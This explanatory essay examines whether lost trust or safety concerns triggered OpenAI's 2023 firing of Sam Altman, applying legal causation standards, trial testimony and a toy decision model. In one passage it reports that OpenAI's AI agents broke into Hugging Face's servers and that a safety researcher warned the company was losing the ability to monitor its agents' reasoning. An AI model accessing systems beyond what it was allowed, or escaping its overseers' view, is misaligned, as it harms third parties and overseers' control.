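Jack Gross had worked for FBL, a financial company, since 1971. In 2003, when he was 54, the company moved him to a new position and gave many of his responsibilities to a woman in her early forties whom he used to supervise. They received the same pay, but he considered the move a demotion and sued under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. FBL said that it was restructuring and that the new job suited his skills better. The trial judge told the jurors to find for Gross if age had played a part, unless FBL proved that it would have demoted him anyway. The jury awarded him $46,945.

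In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services, Inc.* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the approach behind that verdict by five votes to four. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, read "because of" age to mean that age was the reason for the decision, so an employee must prove that the employer would not have acted but for his age. The burden of proof never shifts to the employer. Thomas added that Congress had written the motivating-factor rule into Title VII in 1991 but not into the age statute, and that judges had found the shifting burden hard to explain to juries. Justice John Paul Stevens objected that the age statute uses the same words as Title VII, and that both the Court and Congress had already rejected the but-for standard for Title VII.

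"But-for cause" can sound like "the real cause" or "the main cause". In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the cases of three employees who said their employers had fired them for being gay or transgender. The county fired Gerald Bostock shortly after he joined a gay softball league, and Donald Zarda's employer fired him days after he mentioned that he was gay. A funeral home fired Aimee Stephens after she told it that she planned to live and work as a woman. The employers argued that they had not fired them because of sex.

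Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court, disagreed. He explained that a court applies the but-for test by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. He added that events often have several but-for causes. If a crash happened because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn, each is a but-for cause. An employer that fires a man for being attracted to men would not have fired a woman for the same attraction, so his sex is a but-for cause even if his sexual orientation seems the more important reason.

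The employers made two arguments that also matter outside discrimination law. They said that an employee fired this way would tell a friend that it was for being gay, not for being a man. Gorsuch answered that how people talk does not settle what was a but-for cause. They also objected that the court's comparison, which replaced Bostock with a woman attracted to men, changed his sexual orientation as well as his sex. Gorsuch thought this amounted to demanding that sex be the sole or primary cause.

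That second reply points to a real difficulty, since anyone applying the test has to decide what else should change along with the factor they remove. But the Court's general point is useful for the dispute about Altman. If neither lost trust nor concern about safety would have been enough without the other, both were but-for causes, and evidence for one does not count against the other. *The Coming Causation Revolution in Employment Discrimination Litigation*, a law review article, calls the Court's point "a far cry" from its opinion in Gross's case, which had not explained that a but-for cause need not be the main one.

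### Who loses when the evidence is thin

In most civil cases, the party with the burden of proof must show that its claim is more likely true than not. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 40 percent chance that FBL would have demoted Gross whatever his age. Gross then wins whether he or FBL has the burden, and at 60 percent he loses either way. If jurors could always give a number, the burden would matter only when that number was exactly 50 percent.

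Jurors often cannot tell whether a motive made a difference, because they have to judge what an employer would have done in circumstances that never occurred, and the employer holds much of the evidence. A juror who accepts that age played some part but cannot tell whether it made a difference must find for Gross under the instructions his jury received, and for FBL under the rule the justices adopted.

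The lower courts had made Price Waterhouse's burden heavier by requiring "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have put Hopkins on hold anyway. If a juror takes that to mean a 75 percent chance (another invented number) but puts the chance at 60 percent, the firm loses, even though the juror thinks it would probably have made the same decision. The Supreme Court decided that the ordinary standard was enough.

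The justices made employers bear this risk because an employer who acts on an unlawful motive is responsible for the uncertainty about how much that motive mattered. That argument does not apply to OpenAI's directors, for whom concern about safety was lawful and arguably part of the job. Brennan also explained that when a party fails to prove something it has the burden of proving, the court assumes that it is false. A historian does not have to reach a verdict and can say that nobody knows. Anyone who says the board would have fired Altman anyway needs evidence, and so does anyone who says it would have kept him.

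### Pretext

A pretext is a stated reason that hides the real one. In pretext cases, US courts use a procedure from the 1973 case *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*. The employee makes a basic case for discrimination, the employer gives a lawful reason, and the employee then tries to show that this reason is false. The burden of persuading the court stays with the employee throughout, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Desert Palace, Inc. v. Costa* brief explains.

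Brennan distinguished pretext cases from Hopkins's because asking for "the true reason" makes no sense when there were several. The judge had found that her firm's complaints were not a pretext, but that sex had still influenced the decision. The OpenAI board's statement about candor was a pretext only if the directors did not fire Altman for a lack of candor. If they did fire him for that, but their beliefs about AI made them less willing to tolerate it, the statement was true but incomplete. It is much easier to show that the statement was incomplete than that it was a lie.

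A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell how much a motive contributed to a firing. The company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. That July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that investigated the incident. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), a Fortune article, reports that the company found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the decisions were "about raising safety concerns or speaking out".

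The researchers disputed this in a joint letter and in separate posts. Korbak wrote that the company told him, orally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, although communicating with METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her for opening an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni denied leaking anything and believed that OpenAI had fired the researchers "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests" of the company, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

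If OpenAI invented or exaggerated the violations to get rid of critics, its explanation was a pretext. If the violations were real but OpenAI would have forgiven them in less troublesome employees, its motives were mixed. It may also have dismissed the researchers only for the violations. The public evidence is not enough to tell which is true, because OpenAI has not published its findings and the researchers cannot see its deliberations. Managers, not the board, made these decisions, so the dismissals reveal little about how OpenAI's directors reasoned in 2023.

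### What company law asks of directors

Courts in Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated, sometimes ask about directors' motives too. The best-known early case is *Cheff v. Mathes* (1964). Arnold Maremont, an investor known for buying and liquidating companies, was acquiring shares in Holland Furnace. The directors had the company buy him out for more than the market price. Shareholders sued, saying the directors had spent the company's money to keep their positions.

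The Delaware Supreme Court said that the purchase would be improper if the directors had acted "solely or primarily" to stay in office. Because they might have had a personal interest in the result, they had to show reasonable grounds for thinking that Maremont endangered the company. They could do so by showing good faith and a reasonable investigation. The court found that they had and reversed the trial judge, who had found that they acted to protect their control.

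Identifying the primary purpose means ranking motives, which the but-for test does not require. A minor motive can be necessary if the others would not have been enough without it, and the strongest motive can be unnecessary if the others would have been enough. *Cheff* was about entrenchment, so the closest parallel in the OpenAI case is the struggle over board seats. A Delaware court might have asked whether the directors removed Altman mainly to keep their seats, but it would have had little reason to ask whether safety came first or second among their legitimate reasons.

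Usually a court would not get that far. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors made a business decision on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that it was best for the company. A challenger has to overcome that presumption, for example by showing that the directors had a personal stake in the decision. Choosing and removing the chief executive is one of a board's central tasks, and the rule does not require directors to explain their choice publicly or prove that their reasons were good.

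OpenAI's board could therefore fire Altman and say very little, so its silence is only weak evidence that it was hiding something. But the rule protects directors only in court. It did not help the board persuade the employees and investors whose support it needed, and the presumption of good faith does not show which good-faith reasons the directors had.

In the table below, "the concern" means whichever of the three kinds of safety concern someone is arguing about.

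| Standard | Who has to prove it | What they would have to prove about November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Motivating factor | Someone who says the concern played a part | A director who answered truthfully when she voted would have given the concern as one of her reasons for firing Altman. |
| Same-decision defence | Someone who accepts that the concern played a part but says it changed nothing | Without the concern, the board would still have fired Altman, for other reasons that actually moved it at the time. |
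| But-for cause | Someone who says the concern made the difference | Without the concern, and with everything else as nearly as possible the same, the board would not have fired Altman. Lost trust may have been equally necessary. |
| Pretext | Someone who says the board's public explanation was false | The directors did not fire Altman for a lack of candor, and said that they had in order to hide the concern. |
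| Sole or primary purpose | Someone who says the concern was the main reason | The concern was the directors' only reason or outweighed all their others. |
| Business judgment rule | Someone who challenges the decision in court | Nothing about the concern itself. They would have to show, for example, that the directors were uninformed, acted in bad faith or had a personal stake. |

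## Was the trigger lost trust or a dispute about safety?

The directors' own accounts point to an event as the trigger. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever took complaints about Sam Altman to the independent directors, and they asked him for evidence. Lost trust is not quite a trigger, since trust can erode for years without anyone acting on it. How far safety concerns triggered the dismissal depends on what Sutskever complained about and which complaints led the directors to act.

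### Sutskever goes to the directors

Helen Toner testified that the decision started when Sutskever contacted her to confide his concerns, Ortutay and O'Brien reported. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he dealt with Toner "not too frequently" in 2023 before they talked about Altman's management, and he saw Tasha McCauley at OpenAI about as often as the board met. He told the independent directors that Altman habitually lied, undermined his executives and set them against one another, and they said this concerned them. One of them, most likely Adam D'Angelo, then asked whether he had screenshots.

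The memo therefore came after the complaint, and the directors' request for proof suggests they were already considering what they would do with it. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who interviewed more than a hundred people for an April 2026 New Yorker article, wrote that Toner and McCauley took Sutskever's memos as confirmation of what they already believed.

Some of the complaints the directors had heard earlier were about safety. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Jan Leike, a researcher who worked on keeping advanced AI under human control, emailed board members that OpenAI was "going off the rails on its mission". He wrote that product and revenue came first and safety third. McCauley emailed her fellow directors, arguing that they should scrutinise the company more closely. The board did not dismiss Altman until months after Leike's email, but this is only weak evidence that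 the email was not the trigger, because Sutskever, for one, thought that removing Altman was not feasible until several directors had left.

By the autumn, senior executives were complaining about Altman. Toner testified that her reasons for firing him included concerns that two members of his inner management team had raised with the board, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. She almost certainly meant Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Murati told The New Yorker that the board had asked her for feedback and that everything she shared was accurate.

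Sutskever had wanted Altman gone since before any of the events of autumn 2023. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes a year of collecting evidence, but his deposition suggests he was less methodical. He said that he had considered a removal for at least a year without planning one, and that he put the screenshots together when the directors asked for them. What he told the independent directors could therefore have been a trigger only for them.

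### The memo

Farrow and Marantz, who reviewed Sutskever's memos, described about 70 pages, not 52, of workplace messages and personnel documents with explanatory text. Their count probably includes his separate memo about Greg Brockman.

On the first page of the memo about Altman, Sutskever accused him of "a consistent pattern of lying", followed by the charges about his treatment of executives. Most of the examples discussed in the deposition are about how Altman managed people. In one, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and wanted Altman to fire Brockman. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. In another, Altman told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. A section headed "Subtle Retaliation" covers Altman's response to feedback from Murati.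 Sutskever also wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Farrow and Marantz add allegations that Altman offered the same job to two people and gave contradictory accounts of who should appear on a live stream.

Only one of the sections that came up in the deposition concerns a safety procedure, and Sutskever titled it "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". The DSB, or Deployment Safety Board, was a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed models before release.

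Farrow and Marantz found no single decisive piece of evidence in the memos and thought that any one of the allegations might seem unimportant on its own. It is hard to imagine a board firing a chief executive because he had once dithered over Amodei's demands, although an old story can be a trigger if the directors have only just heard it. Sutskever was arguing that many small stories, taken together, showed that the board could not rely on Altman.

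Sutskever wrote the memo for three directors and tried to keep anyone else from reading it, so he had no reason to tailor his charges to the press or a court. Two of the three, Toner and McCauley, worked for organisations that cared a great deal about AI risk. If he had thought that an unsafe product was his strongest argument, he had every reason to begin with it, but he began by accusing Altman of lying. He may also have chosen charges that he could document, since a general fear about what someone might do with powerful technology is hard to support with screenshots. Even so, the memo is good evidence of what he thought would persuade the directors.

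Sutskever's memo is much weaker evidence of what Altman did. Sutskever got most or all of the screenshots from Murati. She also told him the story about Y Combinator, which she had heard from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Nor did he ask Brockman about her claim that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired him. When Sarah Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him. In the memo he suggested that the directors talk to several colleagues, but he never discussed with the directors whether any of them had. He told Eddy that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge, but had not learned any facts that changed his view. He called the process rushed and attributed that to the board's inexperience.

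These failings matter more for whether Altman deserved to be fired than for why the board fired him, because directors can act on a false report as readily as on a true one.

### What the witnesses said under oath

Toner described to the jury a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and candor, his resistance to the board's oversight, his management practices, and what she called his manipulation of board processes. She did not rank them.

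One of her examples was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which Altman had not told the board about beforehand. Reports differ on how she found out. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered her testimony for The Verge, write that she saw screenshots on Twitter, while according to Business Insider, an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew. Both may have happened. Robertson and Lopatto also report that she was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being very well informed.

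McCauley's reasons were close to Toner's. She said the board had "buckets of concerns", according to Piedmont Exedra, a local Californian news site, in its report on the eighth day of the trial. She mentioned lies, resistance to oversight, complaints from senior leaders and "repeated crisis events" that she blamed on Altman's behaviour. She said other people at the company had begun to copy his dishonesty, and the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe him. She also testified that the stakes for AI safety were about to rise, which is a reason his honesty mattered to her rather than a complaint about what he had done.

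Murati said she had been asking Altman to lead with clarity and stop undercutting her ability to do her job, and she gave the dispute over the Deployment Safety Board as an example. Sutskever confirmed the main charges in his memo and testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". He added that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI.

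Altman said he had not been trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also criticised how the directors had handled his removal. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, opened his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy, and Altman answered "I believe so". When Molo said that business associates had called him a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say that.

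Nobody in these accounts testified that the board removed Altman because a product was dangerous. That is some evidence against a product dispute as the trigger, but the trial was more likely to bring out evidence of dishonesty than of such a dispute. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers cited Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. The judge had also kept existential risk out of the case.

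The witnesses had interests of their own. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats over the decision and have been defending it since. Murati now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab. Altman could have lost his job, because Musk was asking the court to remove him.

Sutskever's interests are harder to judge because they conflict. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup* that, according to texts between Lightcap, Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, Sutskever's stake in OpenAI was worth about $4 billion in November 2023. At his deposition, his lawyer told him not to give a figure. At the trial, he valued the stake at about $5 billion as of November 2025 and $7 billion by May 2026. He guessed that OpenAI was paying his lawyers because he had received no bills and didn't know who else would be paying them.

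Sutskever's position gave him nothing to gain from calling Altman a liar, which makes his testimony about the lying more believable. He did have a financial reason to talk about poor management rather than unsafe products, because evidence of unsafe products could have hurt OpenAI more. But he had left to found Safe Superintelligence, so it might also suit him to say he had acted for safety's sake. His memo is a useful check on both possibilities, because he made the same charges in it before the lawsuit and before he had a rival company.

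Murati's testimony corroborates the memo less than it seems to, because most of the memo came from her. Toner and McCauley provide some independent evidence, since they were describing what Altman had told them or failed to tell them.

### False statements about safety reviews

Three of the incidents in the record concern safety reviews, and they are easy to confuse.

Farrow and Marantz report that in December 2022 Altman assured the board that a safety panel had approved various features in the forthcoming GPT-4. Toner asked for the documentation and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features, which let users adapt the model to specific tasks and deployed it as a personal assistant.

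As McCauley was leaving that meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a TechCrunch article, calls the model GPT-4.

The third incident happened in 2023, when OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4 Turbo. Altman apparently told Murati that the model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board, citing the company's lawyer Jason Kwon. She asked Kwon, who replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she testified Altman was wrong to say the legal team had cleared the model to bypass the review. She also testified that she then made sure the model went through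 the board. An OpenAI representative told The New Yorker that the matter was "not a big deal".

| Incident | What Altman allegedly said or left out | What happened to the review | When the directors heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 features | He told the board that a safety panel had approved them. | The panel had not approved the two most controversial features. | December 2022 or soon after |
| Test in India | He did not tell the board about it. | Microsoft released the model without completing the review. | December 2022 |
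| GPT-4 Turbo | He told Murati that Kwon thought no review was necessary. | Murati says that she sent the model through the review. | By autumn 2023, when they had Sutskever's memo |

At the trial, Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and Musk's paid expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. That assumption seems to combine two incidents. Farrow and Marantz describe a release in India without a completed review, while the allegation about Turbo is that Altman falsely said it needed no review. If Murati is right, Turbo did get a review before its release.

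*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* could mislead readers in a related way. It lists the deployment in India among the red flags that led to the firing, and its next sentence places "that incident" after Sutskever and Murati had complained about Altman's management. "That incident" is presumably the firing. A reader who took it to be the test in India would place the breach too late and could mistake it for a trigger, although the directors had known about it for eleven months.

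A lie about a safety review involves both trust and safety, since a director could object to it because it is untrue or because it concerns a safety procedure. Reviews work only if people are truthful about which models need them, so lying about one damages the procedure even if the model turns out to be harmless. Schizer made a similar point when he said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model was safe.

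We can classify a director's objection by asking how she would have reacted if one feature had been different. If she would have been nearly as alarmed had Altman openly argued for releasing GPT-4 Turbo without a review, she was objecting to the lack of review. If she would have been nearly as alarmed had he misreported Kwon's opinion about an office lease, she was objecting to the dishonesty. If neither would have troubled her much, she was objecting to the combination, and both explanations are partly right.

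The evidence suggests that Sutskever's concern about GPT-4 Turbo was mainly dishonesty, not safety. He cited the episode as an example of Altman lying. When Eddy asked him whether the model had gone through the Deployment Safety Board, he did not know, and he admitted that he had only second-hand knowledge of whether Altman had supported or opposed the review. Someone mainly worried about an unsafe release would have wanted to find out first whether the model had been reviewed. Kwon's message does not prove that Altman lied, since Altman could have misunderstood him, but Sutskever believed that he had.

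The Turbo story doesn't quite match the board's public explanation, though. The directors said that Altman had not been candid with them, but in this case he was talking to Murati. The story could have influenced their decision only by making them doubt what he told everyone, including the board.

Altman gave his answer about the GPT-4 features to the directors, and Toner could check it herself. In a podcast interview in May 2024, she complained that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Her complaint was about both inaccuracy and safety, because the board needed the information to judge whether those processes worked.

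The test in India is the most plausible example of a real dispute about process, because a model reached users before the review was complete. No one has reported that Altman said anything false about it. But candor includes telling a board unprompted what it needs to know, so a director could fairly blame him for staying silent. Both incidents helped form the pattern that Toner and McCauley described and made Sutskever's complaint easier to believe, but they were almost a year old when the board voted and did not trigger its decision.

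### The quarrel over Toner's paper

The quarrel over Toner's October 2023 paper may have been more about trust than safety. The paper criticised OpenAI for not being cautious enough, but the directors may have cared less about that criticism than about Altman's attempt to remove her, or his alleged false statement that McCauley wanted her to go.

The paper's criticism is hard to treat as the trigger, because Sutskever, one of the four people who voted to dismiss Altman, had agreed with Altman about the paper. In his deposition, Sutskever said he thought it was strange for an OpenAI director to have written it and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and at one point he supported her leaving. He did not remember what the criticism was, only that the paper praised Anthropic.

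The alleged falsehood is a better candidate. The independent directors had to take most of Sutskever's memo on trust, but McCauley knew what she had and had not said. If a colleague reported that Altman had attributed to her something she had not said, she could judge whether Altman was telling the truth without Murati or a screenshot. The episode therefore matters more than its place in the memo suggests, because it gave the directors first-hand experience of what Sutskever was accusing Altman of. Altman disputes this account, and the episode may be one of the misunderstandings he spoke of at the trial.

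If Toner's paper had instead criticised how OpenAI treated artists, and Altman had responded the same way, McCauley would still have had her complaint about his honesty and Toner hers about his trying to remove her. On that reasoning, the quarrel was about trust and control of the board, and safety was the subject that set it off. A director who relied on the board to keep the company careful might well have been alarmed that Altman was trying to remove a colleague for speaking up about safety. But Toner's reasons, as she gave them under oath, were about honesty, oversight and manipulation of the board, and she did not present the firing as a defence of what she had written.

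Reports also differ on how long Sutskever and the independent directors had been talking secretly. The New York Times reported months, while Farrow and Marantz reported weeks. If the talks had lasted for months, a quarrel in October cannot have started them, although it may have hardened the directors' views.

### What the denials leave open

People who say that safety had nothing to do with the firing rely heavily on public statements. The board's statement of 17 November 2023 is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the directors were following legal advice when they said only that Altman had not been consistently candid. Lawyers would probably have recommended an equally guarded statement if the dispute had been over a dangerous product, since the company would not have wanted to announce that it had one.

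As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a board that had lost trust in its chief executive would issue a statement like OpenAI's 90 percent of the time, and a board that had quarrelled with him about an unsafe product would do so 60 percent of the time. Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should then put the chance of lost trust at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent. Sutskever's memo is stronger evidence. Suppose there was an 80 percent chance that he would open it by accusing Altman of lying if his complaint was distrust, and a 20 percent chance if it was an unsafe product. The same person should then move from 60 percent to about 86 percent. Even this gives the public statement too much weight, because it treats the two documents as independent evidence, and the directors had read the memo before they issued the statement.

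Lightcap told staff that the firing had nothing to do with the company's safety practices. Taken literally, that is too broad, because the directors' complaints included false statements about safety reviews. But he was trying to reassure employees that nobody had discovered a hidden danger or a crime, and nothing in the testimony contradicts him on that narrower point.

Emmett Shear, whom the board brought in as interim chief executive, wrote on X on 20 November that he had checked the board's reasons before accepting the job. He said the directors had not removed Altman over any "specific disagreement on safety" and that their reasoning was completely different. He added that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models. Shear was better placed than Lightcap to know the board's reasons because he had asked the people who made the decision.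 But he also needed anxious employees and investors to stay, and an assurance that the board was not trying to stop the company's work would help him keep them.

Toner made her statement on 29 November, when she formally left the board. She wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, which was its role and responsibility, and that the directors were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work. Of the four denials, only hers came from someone who voted. Unlike Lightcap and Shear, she denied a motive and not only a dispute, but the motive she denied was narrow. A director who wants to supervise a company closely may be happy with its speed, or may want to supervise it because she thinks the technology is dangerous.

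OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the WilmerHale review has the longest list of concerns ruled out as causes: product safety, security, the pace of development, the company's finances, and its statements to investors, customers and business partners. The lawyers had seen far more than any outsider, and their conclusion that trust had broken down agrees with what the directors later said under oath.

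The review warrants caution. Six people close to it told Farrow and Marantz that it seemed designed to limit transparency. An employee interviewed for the review said the investigators were interested in the events around the firing, not in the history of Altman's integrity. People involved said the lawyers briefed Lawrence Summers and Bret Taylor orally and never wrote a report. Taylor called the review thorough and independent, and some of the lawyers said it had followed the facts wherever they led. Sutskever, whom the investigators also interviewed, told Eddy he had no reason to doubt Summers's and Taylor's independence but had been too far from the process to judge its integrity.

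These criticisms are mostly about whether the review was too kind to Altman. Investigators who wanted to protect him could have had a reason to describe the firing as a breakdown in personal relations, since a finding that he had misled the board about safety reviews would have been more damaging. The summary is therefore not enough on its own, but the memo and the sworn testimony of three of the four people who voted support the same conclusion about the trigger. Two of those three, Toner and McCauley, had no wish to protect him.

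| Denial | It would be false if | It could still be true if |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcap's memo, 18 November 2023 | The directors were responding to something wrong with the company's safety practices. | The directors were responding to poor communication, and beliefs about AI made them less willing to put up with it. |
| Shear's post, 20 November 2023 | The directors fired Altman because they disagreed with him about a particular safety question. | They had no such disagreement but thought that a person in his position had to be unusually trustworthy. |
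| Toner's statement, 29 November 2023 | The directors wanted to slow OpenAI's work down. | They wanted to supervise the work properly because they thought it could do great harm. |
| OpenAI's summary, March 2024 | The decision grew out of worries about product safety or the pace of development. | It grew out of distrust, and a duty to the mission made the distrust harder to live with. |

All four deny, in one sense or another, that safety was the trigger, but none denies that beliefs about AI or a duty to the mission were in the background. Shear came closest to denying this when he called the reasoning completely different, though the airline's manager could also truthfully say that the mechanic's time sheet was a completely different matter from the state of the airline's aircraft.

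In November 2023 reporters were asking whether the board had quarrelled with Altman over a product, a breakthrough or the speed of the company, and people answered that question, so it would be a mistake to read that gap as a hint. Anyone who thinks the directors' beliefs about AI made them less forgiving needs evidence from the directors that they reasoned this way.

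## How could beliefs about AI risk make candor matter more?

A director who believes that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm has more to lose by trusting the wrong chief executive. If she learns that he misled a colleague about a minor matter, she may wonder what he would hide about a serious one. On this explanation, the OpenAI directors' beliefs about AI, or their sense of duty to the mission, made them react more strongly to evidence that Altman was not candid.

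The idea would make both sides of the argument partly right, which makes it attractive but isn't evidence for it. Beliefs about AI risk could have affected the vote in several ways, and each would have left different evidence.

### A duty to humanity

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary must put another party's interests before their own, as a trustee does for a child who has inherited money. Directors of an ordinary company owe that loyalty to the company and its shareholders.

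The sentence comes from a passage on sharing the benefits of AGI, not the one on safety. Just before it, OpenAI promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and after it, to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. A director who thought a dishonest chief executive was gaining power that nobody could check could therefore think he endangered the mission, even if she didn't expect AI to kill anyone.

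The charter is a statement of principles, and the directors' legal duties came from elsewhere. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposes OpenAI's restructuring plans, argues from the articles of incorporation that the founders gave the nonprofit a legally enforceable duty to favour the public over investors. Piedmont Exedra reports that David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, told the jury that the directors of any nonprofit owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission, and may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing that mission.

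OpenAI's directors had particular reason to care about candor because they thought a great deal could go wrong and could see little of it for themselves. A duty to a mission does not by itself make lying worse. The board of a charity that runs food banks, for example, might put up with an evasive manager as long as the food arrived.

### Four routes from belief to removal

Beliefs about AI risk most directly make candor matter more by raising the potential loss from a falsehood. Suppose a chief executive tells the board that a product has passed its reviews when it has not. At most software companies, the worst result would be angry customers and a lawsuit. But a director who thinks a sufficiently capable AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, or escape human control, would believe the same falsehood could lead to irreversible harm. She would also expect the potential loss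 to grow as models improve, so a habit she tolerated in 2019 might alarm her in 2023.

All boards depend on the chief executive for much of what they know, but most can also learn of problems from auditors, regulators and the share price. OpenAI's directors had fewer ways to find out. Robertson and Lopatto report Toner's testimony that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test them for safety. After she learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, she concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". A board that cannot check what the chief executive tells it has to rely on his honesty. That would be true of any poorly informed board, but it matters more to directors who fear that what they are not being told could be catastrophic.

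A director may also see damage to the company as less of a disaster than an ordinary board would. Removing a popular chief executive can wreck a business, and ordinary directors must count that as harm to the people they serve. In its charter, OpenAI said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. It also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, for example one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Not For Private Gain quotes Greg Brockman, whom the directors removed as chairman, as saying that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI" but for AGI to go well for humanity. A director who sees OpenAI as a means to that end may accept a greater risk of breaking it.

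Finally, if an organisation appoints directors because they care about AI safety, their estimates of what could go wrong will decide how they vote. According to Piedmont Exedra, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned that the directors who joined after Altman's return did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors.

In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever agreed that he had been waiting for the right moment to replace Altman, which he said meant a time when the majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That moment came after several directors had left in quick succession, for what he called different reasons. On this account, the remaining directors' independence from Altman mattered, whatever they thought about AI.

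### A model with invented numbers

A simple model makes it easier to see what each route does. Suppose a director votes to remove the chief executive if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that trusting him leads to a serious failure, L is how bad that failure would be, and C is the cost of removing him. The units are arbitrary, and every number below is invented.

Suppose a director has some doubts about the chief executive's honesty, so that p is 0.1. She thinks a serious failure would be about as bad as at any large company, so L is 100, and she puts C at 30. Her expected loss from trusting him is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is less than 30, so she votes to keep him. A second director reads the same evidence and has the same doubts, but thinks a failure could be ten times worse. Her expected loss is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, which is more than 30, so she votes to remove him.

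The second director would keep the chief executive if he were honest, because with a p of 0.01 her expected loss would be 10. This fits with directors who worried about AI having worked with Altman for years. The first director, who has no special fear of AI, would also vote for removal if the evidence were damning enough. With a p of 0.5, her expected loss would be 50.

Dividing both sides by L gives C/L as the level of distrust at which each director acts. This is 30/100, or 30 percent, for the first director and 30/1,000, or 3 percent, for the second. Their beliefs about AI therefore change the vote only when p is between 3 and 30 percent, because both would keep him below that range and remove him above it. On this model, whether safety concerns made the difference at OpenAI depends on whether the directors' distrust of Altman was within that range.

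The information route affects p. Suppose the chief executive has a 20 percent chance of concealing a serious problem, and the board has a 50 percent chance of not finding out some other way. Then p is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the board had its own inspectors, who missed only one problem in ten, p would be 0.02, and even the second director would keep him, since 0.02 × 1,000 is only 20. Better sources of information could have been an alternative to removing him.

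A director who thinks that others could fulfil the mission would see less harm in damaging the company, so she might put C at 8 instead of 30. With p at 0.1 and L at 100, she would vote for removal although she is no more alarmed than the first director. Choosing different directors could therefore change the outcome without changing anyone's estimates.

| Case | p | L | p × L | C | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
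| Some doubts, ordinary stakes | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 30 | Keep |
| Some doubts, high stakes | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 30 | Remove |
| Honest executive, high stakes | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 30 | Keep |
| Damning evidence, ordinary stakes | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 30 | Remove |
| Some doubts, high stakes, board has its own inspectors | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 | 30 | Keep |
| Some doubts, ordinary stakes, others could fulfil the mission | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 8 | Remove |
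| Some doubts, high stakes, removal also dangerous | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 300 | Keep |

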